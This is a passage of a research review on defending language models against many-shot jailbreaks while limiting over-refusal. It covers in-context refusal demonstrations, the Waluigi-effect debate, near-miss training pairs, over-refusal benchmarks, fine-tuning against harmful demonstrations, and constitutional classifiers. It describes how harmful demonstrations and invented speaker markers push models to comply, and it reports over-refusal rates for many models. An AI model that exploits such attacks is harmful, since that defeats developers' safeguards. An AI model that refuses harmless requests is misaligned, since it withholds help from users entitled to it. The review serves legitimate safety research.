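One refusal at the start of the context reduced compliance nearly as much as the ten in Chen and colleagues' run of in-context defence, which left compliance at 55.0%. Adding more early refusals seems to help very little. Moving one to the end helps far more, so position explains most of the gap between SafeEnd and in-context defence.

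One possible reason is that models give more weight to recent examples, as Dai and Patel saw in mixed contexts. If Gupta and colleagues' decay factor for coin flips (0.47 for this model) applied here, the last of 33 examples would carry 53% of the total weight. A refusal in the middle would carry almost none, yet a refusal placed there lowered compliance by 21 percentage points.

The test also changed two things at once. The refusals at the start and in the middle came before the request, while the one at the end came after it. Chen and colleagues didn't test a refusal placed after the demonstrations and before the request. If that also brought compliance down to around 4%, recency would be enough to explain the effect. If compliance stayed near 40%, the effect would depend on having something between the request and the answer. Anil and colleagues' warning, the other defence that worked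 well, also came partly after the request.

On ordinary tasks, examples placed after the request usually do worse than examples placed early in the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the same five examples in four positions across eight tasks and ten models. Accuracy was generally highest with the examples at the very start of the system prompt, although the best position varied with the task and the model. On question-answering tasks, moving the examples from just before the question to just after it changed more than 30% of the answers but did not improve accuracy.

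So late examples can strongly affect an answer without teaching the task well. That may be enough for a defence, which only has to stop the harmful answer. But if SafeEnd worked purely by disruption, it should have damaged ordinary answers more than it did.

### Refusals shown as mistakes

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) report that adding refusals presented as mistakes strengthens a many-shot context, although their method includes other changes too.

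The likelihood ratio gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the museum's prompt shows a refusal to value a clock and labels it a mistake. That label is very unlikely under the rule "decline valuations" and quite likely under "answer everything", so it shifts the probability sharply towards the second rule. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini copied reckless replies but not when the prompt labelled them as negative examples, which suggests that at least one recent model can take such labels into account.

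Suppose instead that the marked mistake is a refusal to say how old the clock is. The desk should have answered under both rules, so the correction hardly helps to choose between them, but it is evidence against a third rule, "decline anything about visitors' belongings". Correcting a refusal of a harmless request could therefore reduce over-refusal without weakening the refusals a developer wants to keep. This only works if the model takes into account which request was refused. A model biased towards short rules, as those in the "bnik" experiment were, might learn that refusing is always wrong.

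### Does naming a behaviour invite its opposite?

All of these defences would be riskier than they look if showing a refusal as the wanted response could also make it easier to get the model to comply. In *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post*, Nardo (2023) conjectured that, in general, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. He calls the well-behaved character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after the Nintendo video game hero and his scheming counterpart.

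*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later critique, lists Nardo's reasons for the effect. Stories tend to pair heroes with villains, and people often state a rule where others break it, so opposites occur close together in the training text. Reversing a character is also easier than describing one from scratch. The critique measures the difficulty of specifying a character in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that character. If a rude, rule-breaking librarian has a probability of one in a million, specifying her takes about 20 bits. Once the prompt has described a polite, law-abiding librarian, the rude one might have a probability of one in eight, so specifying her would take only 3 bits.

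Nardo also argued that any long conversation will eventually turn bad, because one bad act rules out the hero, but good behaviour never rules out a villain, who may be pretending. A commenter countered with an example in which Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds on Luigi, so after ten of them Waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025. Before any letters are written, the chance that a B will ever appear is 50%, whereas Nardo's argument implies that it is certain.

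Another commenter pointed out that the argument could still hold for a model whose context holds only the last ten letters. Waluigi's probability could then never drop below 1 in 1,025, so a B would eventually appear. If he wrote only Bs from then on, the model would never switch back. Nardo accepted that the change isn't inevitable but maintained that a limited context favours waluigis. Current models have far longer contexts, so this minimum probability is much lower.

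Other commenters doubted the evidence, which came largely from early conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One noted that ChatGPT had become harder to manipulate with further training. Another got ChatGPT to give one bad answer and found that it went back to behaving well on the next requests, though this was not a careful test.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* adds two objections. Many traits have no exact opposite. The opposite of a preacher, for example, could be an atheist, a satanist or a scientist. And a simple trait shouldn't show the effect, because a model that has already learned the word "unkind" doesn't need a description of kindness to reach that trait. Refusal has a clear opposite in compliance, so the first objection doesn't apply to it. But compliance is a very simple behaviour, so by the second objection, showing a refusal should do little to make compliance easier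 to reach.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. They describe a model as several component distributions Pᵢ multiplied together, each raised to a weight βᵢ, with weights that add up to 1:

P(output) ∝ P₁(output)^β₁ × P₂(output)^β₂ × …

If a developer increases Luigi's weight but allows the model's overall behaviour to change only slightly, the weights of other components have to change to offset the extra push. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and the total push in his direction may grow by only a quarter of what that rise would cause alone. Then an exactly opposite component of equal strength has to gain at least 0.075, unless components on Luigi's side lose weight.

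The simplest case in the paper overlooks that any weight one component gains must come from another. In that case, Waluigi is the only opposing component and no other component loses weight, so Luigi can gain weight only if Waluigi loses it. The theorem can still apply when the weight comes from a neutral component.

A bigger limitation is that the analysis assumes overall behaviour barely changes. Safety training is meant to change it a great deal, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with Llama. When behaviour changes that much, nothing has to offset the push towards Luigi. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not match anything identifiable inside a real model.

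They also prove that, under the same small limit on change, bringing out the unwanted character and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good one alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a related practical result, that eliciting a trait during training can suppress it at test time. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to mathematics problems with a system prompt telling it to always respond in German. This training changes the weights, so it doesn't test the effect of showing a refusal in a prompt.

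One commenter on Nardo's post suggested comparing how often waluigi-like behaviour appears in a model before and after safety training. Nobody seems to have published that comparison as a test of the conjecture. Wei and colleagues' adaptive attacks come close to testing it for refusals in the context, because the algorithm could exploit any weakness that the refusals created. The attacks succeeded less often on all three models when the context included refusals, and less often with two refusals than with one. If showing refusals made compliance easier to bring out, the attacks should have succeeded more often.

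## Can near-miss pairs in training make refusals harder to move?

A refusal shown in a prompt helps only while it stays in the prompt. Developers can instead put close counterexamples into the training data, where they change the weights. Hamdan and Yuret found that training on plausible wrong answers to science questions helped more than training on unrelated ones. For refusals, the close counterexample is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

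### How a refusal becomes too broad

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write political propaganda, using only requests for propaganda, each followed by a refusal. All of these requests are about politics, so "refuse propaganda" and "refuse politics" fit the training data equally well, and the model may go on to refuse a student who asks why a government lost an election. Adding two requests about the same election would separate the two rules, if one were for an explanation, which the model should give, and the other for propaganda, which it should refuse.

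A small linear model shows why the harmless request in a pair has to closely resemble the harmful one. The model scores a request by adding up a weight for each of its features, and training aims for a score of +1 on requests it should refuse and −1 on requests it should answer. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent runs until the model fits its examples.

| Training examples | Weight on politics | Weight on propaganda | Score for a factual question about politics |
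|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda, refused | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The same, plus a recipe, answered | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| The same propaganda, plus a factual question about politics, answered | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The recipe shares no features with the propaganda, so it doesn't move the refusal boundary. Only the near miss teaches the model to refuse because of the propaganda rather than the topic.

However, the score for political propaganda is 1 in all three rows. The pair changes which requests the model refuses without making it refuse propaganda any more firmly. A more accurate boundary between harmful and harmless requests might still help against demonstrations. Dai and Patel's statistics suggest that Llama treats an answer to an alarming but harmless question as partial evidence that it should answer harmful ones. A model that separated the two more cleanly might stop doing so, but this would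 need a separate test.

### How researchers test the boundary

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten groups of 25. Each group resembles harmful requests in a different way. Some prompts use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", some use a figure of speech, and others ask about violence in a video game. The researchers then made the smallest edits they could to turn these into 200 unsafe prompts, for example by replacing the Python process that a user wants to kill with a person. These unsafe prompts are near misses, though the paper doesn't use that term. They were included to catch models that answer everything, which would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

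Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting, meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words, but this doesn't explain all their results. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in a safe context such as a game. Most of these refusals showed that it had recognised the context but hadn't learned to respond differently because of it.

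*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated 80,000 borderline prompts automatically. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into five harmless variants, and three other models voted on whether the variants were safe. A hard subset holds about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to detect models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so safer models generally over-refused more.

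In a check against expert labels, the three models' vote classed 16% of harmful prompts as safe, and Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts they keep are harmful. That share is probably higher in the hard subset, because choosing prompts that several models refuse also favours harmful ones.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the most recent results, obtained by sending each prompt once to six commercial models in August 2026. FalseReject is a newer and harder set of harmless requests. The table counts only refusals that the model itself wrote.

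| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest barely separates these models any more, but the harder sets still do.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier that detects harmful content can't measure over-refusal, because a refusal of a harmless question is safe text. Matching stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. Across all the prompts in Jordan's test, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses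 more conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judge models gave 11.5%.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same case as the propaganda example. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Training it on about 40,000 harmful political requests with refusals raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. Most of those prompts have nothing to do with politics, so the model had learned a rule even broader than refusing all political requests.

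Qwen generated its own training responses, a method called self-distillation. To get refusals, the researchers added an instruction to refuse, kept the responses that a classifier accepted, and left the instruction out of the training data. After one attempt per request, 19.9% of the requests had no usable refusal, and these may well be the requests the model most needs to learn from. Retrying with stronger instructions cut this to 0.2%.

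On harmless requests, the training penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The penalty is the forward KL divergence, which for each token is

Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a possible next token, p is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree.

To make boundary pairs, the researchers had a model rewrite each harmful request as both a paraphrase, which should be refused, and a harmless request on the same topic, which should be answered. They added about 5,000 of the harmless versions to the training data and tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones.

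Training with the near-miss pairs cut the error rate, averaged over the two sides, from 20.5% to 8.2%, but the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 8.1% to 12.3%.

It's also unclear how much the pairing contributed. The comparison didn't include a version of the model trained on ordinary political questions without harmful counterparts, so extra practice at answering political questions might explain much of the effect. The two requests in a pair share a topic and differ in intent, but their wording can differ in other ways, so they are less closely matched than Winston's near misses. All the main experiments used one model and one topic. López-Ávila and colleagues evaluated the model on single requests with no earlier turns, so their results don't show how demonstrations would affect its refusals.

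The source of the harmless answers also mattered. A separate comparison replaced another model's answers with Qwen's own, after checking that they weren't refusals. This cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose modestly.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses a model's own answers, here to harmless requests framed like jailbreaks. The model answers each request four times, and the request goes into the training data if at least one answer isn't a refusal. The larger of the two models refused 17.5% of attempts. If its refusals were spread evenly across requests, nearly every request would pass this filter, but only 91% did. The model must therefore refuse about one request in eleven almost every time. The filter removes those requests, although they are the ones on which the model most needs correcting.

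A much smaller training set can balance the two kinds of error. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, chose 1,200 harmful requests and wrote 1,200 borderline ones. To choose them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which people can interpret, such as one for financial fraud. A feature counts as related to safety if it is active more often in safety data than in general data:

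score = log(p_safety / (1 − p_safety)) − log(p_general / (1 − p_general))

Each p is the share of prompts that activate the feature. Using log odds keeps common features from outweighing rare ones. A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. When it didn't divide by length, it favoured long jailbreak prompts, and the trained model did worse on plain harmful requests.

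Gemini 3.0 Flash produced the borderline half by rewriting OR-Bench prompts to sound more alarming until a separate safety classifier flagged them. It also checked that the prompts were still harmless. A human reviewer judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

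| Training data | Examples | Safe on harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and borderline | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% | 82.3 |
| Harmful only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% | 60.3 |
| Borderline only | 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% | 77.0 |
| WildJailbreak, an existing dataset | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% | 79.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that safety training should teach a model where the boundary lies instead of having it memorise two kinds of response. The comparison shows that a model needs examples from both sides, but it doesn't test near-miss pairs, because the two halves came from different datasets and had unmatched prompts. The average also obscures a weak result. The Llama model trained on the small set refused 34.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 6.4% after training on all of WildJailbreak. The safety tests included jailbreak prompts but no lists of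 demonstrations.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, report the best balance between safety and over-refusal of these training studies. They train a model to look up written safety rules when a prompt seems to call for them, and reward it both for safe replies and for answering borderline prompts. Qwen3-8B's average safety score rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, and its average over-refusal fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. But the borderline training prompts came from OR-Bench, as did one of the five over-refusal tests. On the other four, average over-refusal rose from 2.6% to 4.1%, which is still a small increase compared with the gain in safety. None of the tests measured resistance to demonstrations.

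These pairs and mixtures all vary the request, whereas preference optimisation varies the response to a fixed request. After a round of preference optimisation, harmless demonstrations no longer influenced OLMo. Nobody appears to have used prompts with many demonstrations to compare the two kinds of training.

### Training against the demonstrations themselves

Ackerman and Panickssery did measure resistance to demonstrations. They combined a change to the input with a change to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

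Sanitisation, the change to the input, strips user input of the special markers that show who is speaking in a chat. Demonstrations are more convincing when these markers make them look like the model's own earlier replies. A company that hosts a model can remove the markers, but users can then invent substitutes, so the researchers used real markers in half of their many-shot training prompts and invented ones in the other half.

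Each of these prompts contained at least 8 demonstrations of harmful answers or insults. The training loss covered only the proper response at the end, so the model was never trained to predict the demonstrations. The rest of the data was science and everyday conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles in which the model had to continue the pattern.

The table gives the share of responses that one judge model rated appropriate, before and after fine-tuning, with the real markers in place. The second and third sets of harmful requests came from sources that the researchers hadn't used in training.

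| Test set | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 48 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 95% → 98% | 96% → 98% | 56% → 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 99% → 100% | 94% → 100% | 71% → 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 99% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 79% → 96% (28 demonstrations) |
| Insults | 98% → 98% | 58% → 98% | 4% → 100% |

The first column hardly changes. A test on single requests, like those in the boundary-pair studies, would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

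Ackerman and Panickssery separated the intercept from the slope on logarithmic axes, as Anil and colleagues had. A higher value means that the bad answer is less likely, and a negative slope means that demonstrations make it more likely. These are the values with sanitised input:

| Test set | Intercept before | Intercept after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
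| Harmful requests, second set | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Insults | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.013 | +0.005 |

For insults, all of the improvement came from the slope. By 48 demonstrations, the change in slope adds up to about 0.10 on this scale, twice the largest change in any intercept. Anil and colleagues' targeted training instead raised the intercept and left the slope unchanged.

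Sanitisation without fine-tuning made 99% to 100% of responses appropriate on the three sets of harmful requests, but only 27% on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model did not understand the invented markers. A larger model might understand them, which would make sanitisation alone less useful.

After the training, the model could still do ordinary in-context learning. Given up to 64 examples in which a string of zeros and ones became a string of "evens" and "odds", with no instructions, it did as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the noise. On 200 hard OR-Bench prompts, it refused significantly less often than before, even though the training had taught it to resist harmful demonstrations.

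The fine-tuned model did worse in long harmless conversations. When a judge compared both models' replies in real users' conversations, it preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explained less. Its refusals were better, though, and addressed the particular request instead of offering a stock apology. The researchers expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the style.

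### Must a good learner also learn bad patterns?

Any defence of this kind faces a general objection. In-context learning is useful because a model can pick up patterns that its developers never anticipated. A list of harmful answers is also a pattern, so a model that can learn any pattern must be able to learn that one. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless tasks follow similar power laws, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem that some prompt can always bring back a behaviour that training has only made rare.

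Some of Ackerman and Panickssery's failed experiments support the objection. Before settling on fine-tuning, they tried activation steering, adding vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. They varied the vectors, layers and strength, but every version either failed to stop the attack or stopped it but also disrupted normal in-context processing.

Fine-tuning avoided the problem. The slopes were positive on three of the four test sets, meaning that more harmful demonstrations made the harmful answer slightly less likely. This suggests that the model still learned from its context but learned something different, perhaps that a long run of bad answers is a sign of an attack. A person can read fifty insults and understand what they have in common without writing another, so the objection is wrong to assume that recognising a pattern means continuing it.

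The theorem still holds, but it applies less well here. It requires each bad sentence in the prompt to be evidence for the badly behaved part of the model, and in these tests the demonstrations had become weak evidence against that part. Another kind of prompt might still work. A longer one might too, particularly on the first set of harmful requests, where the slope stayed negative.

The evidence that the resistance is selective is also limited. The harmless task that the model could still learn from examples was a symbol puzzle, and the training data included number puzzles to protect that ability. Nobody tested whether the model could still learn from examples to write in a fictional villain's voice or to label insults for a moderation team. These tasks are harmless but contain harmful-looking text, so they are the near misses for this kind of training. The training data contrasted lists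 of harmful answers with number puzzles, which differ in almost every respect. A closer pair would be two lists of the same length and format, one with answers to harmful requests and the other with answers to borderline ones. The model would be trained to break the pattern in the first list and continue the pattern in the second.

### A separate classifier

Developers can also leave the final decision to a second system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response in isolation. The newer "exchange classifier" reads the prompt, then keeps checking the response in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes it. This catches responses that look innocent without the request.

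Running a language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
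|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less clear because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The paper also highlights a fall in refused traffic from 0.38%, but that figure comes from the original 2025 system. Compared with the version in the first row, refused traffic fell by about a third.

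The paper gives no separate result for many-shot prompts. A classifier that reads the whole context should detect them easily, since the demonstrations contain harmful text. But those demonstrations could also affect the output of a classifier built from a language model, and ruling this out would take a test.

A refusal rate of one conversation in 2,000 is low, but the errors fall mostly on people whose work is close to the boundary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the original system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The newer system's probe, which needs little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the full classifiers did.

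Jordan's results show the same drawback in a current product. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the combined blocks and refusals. Training the model to draw the boundary better would not reduce the classifier's blocks.

The classifier needs its own close counterexamples. The written rules for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier, describe both the behaviour to block and the legitimate requests on the same subject, such as historical discussion or support for victims. Its developers settle both descriptions before they generate any training data.
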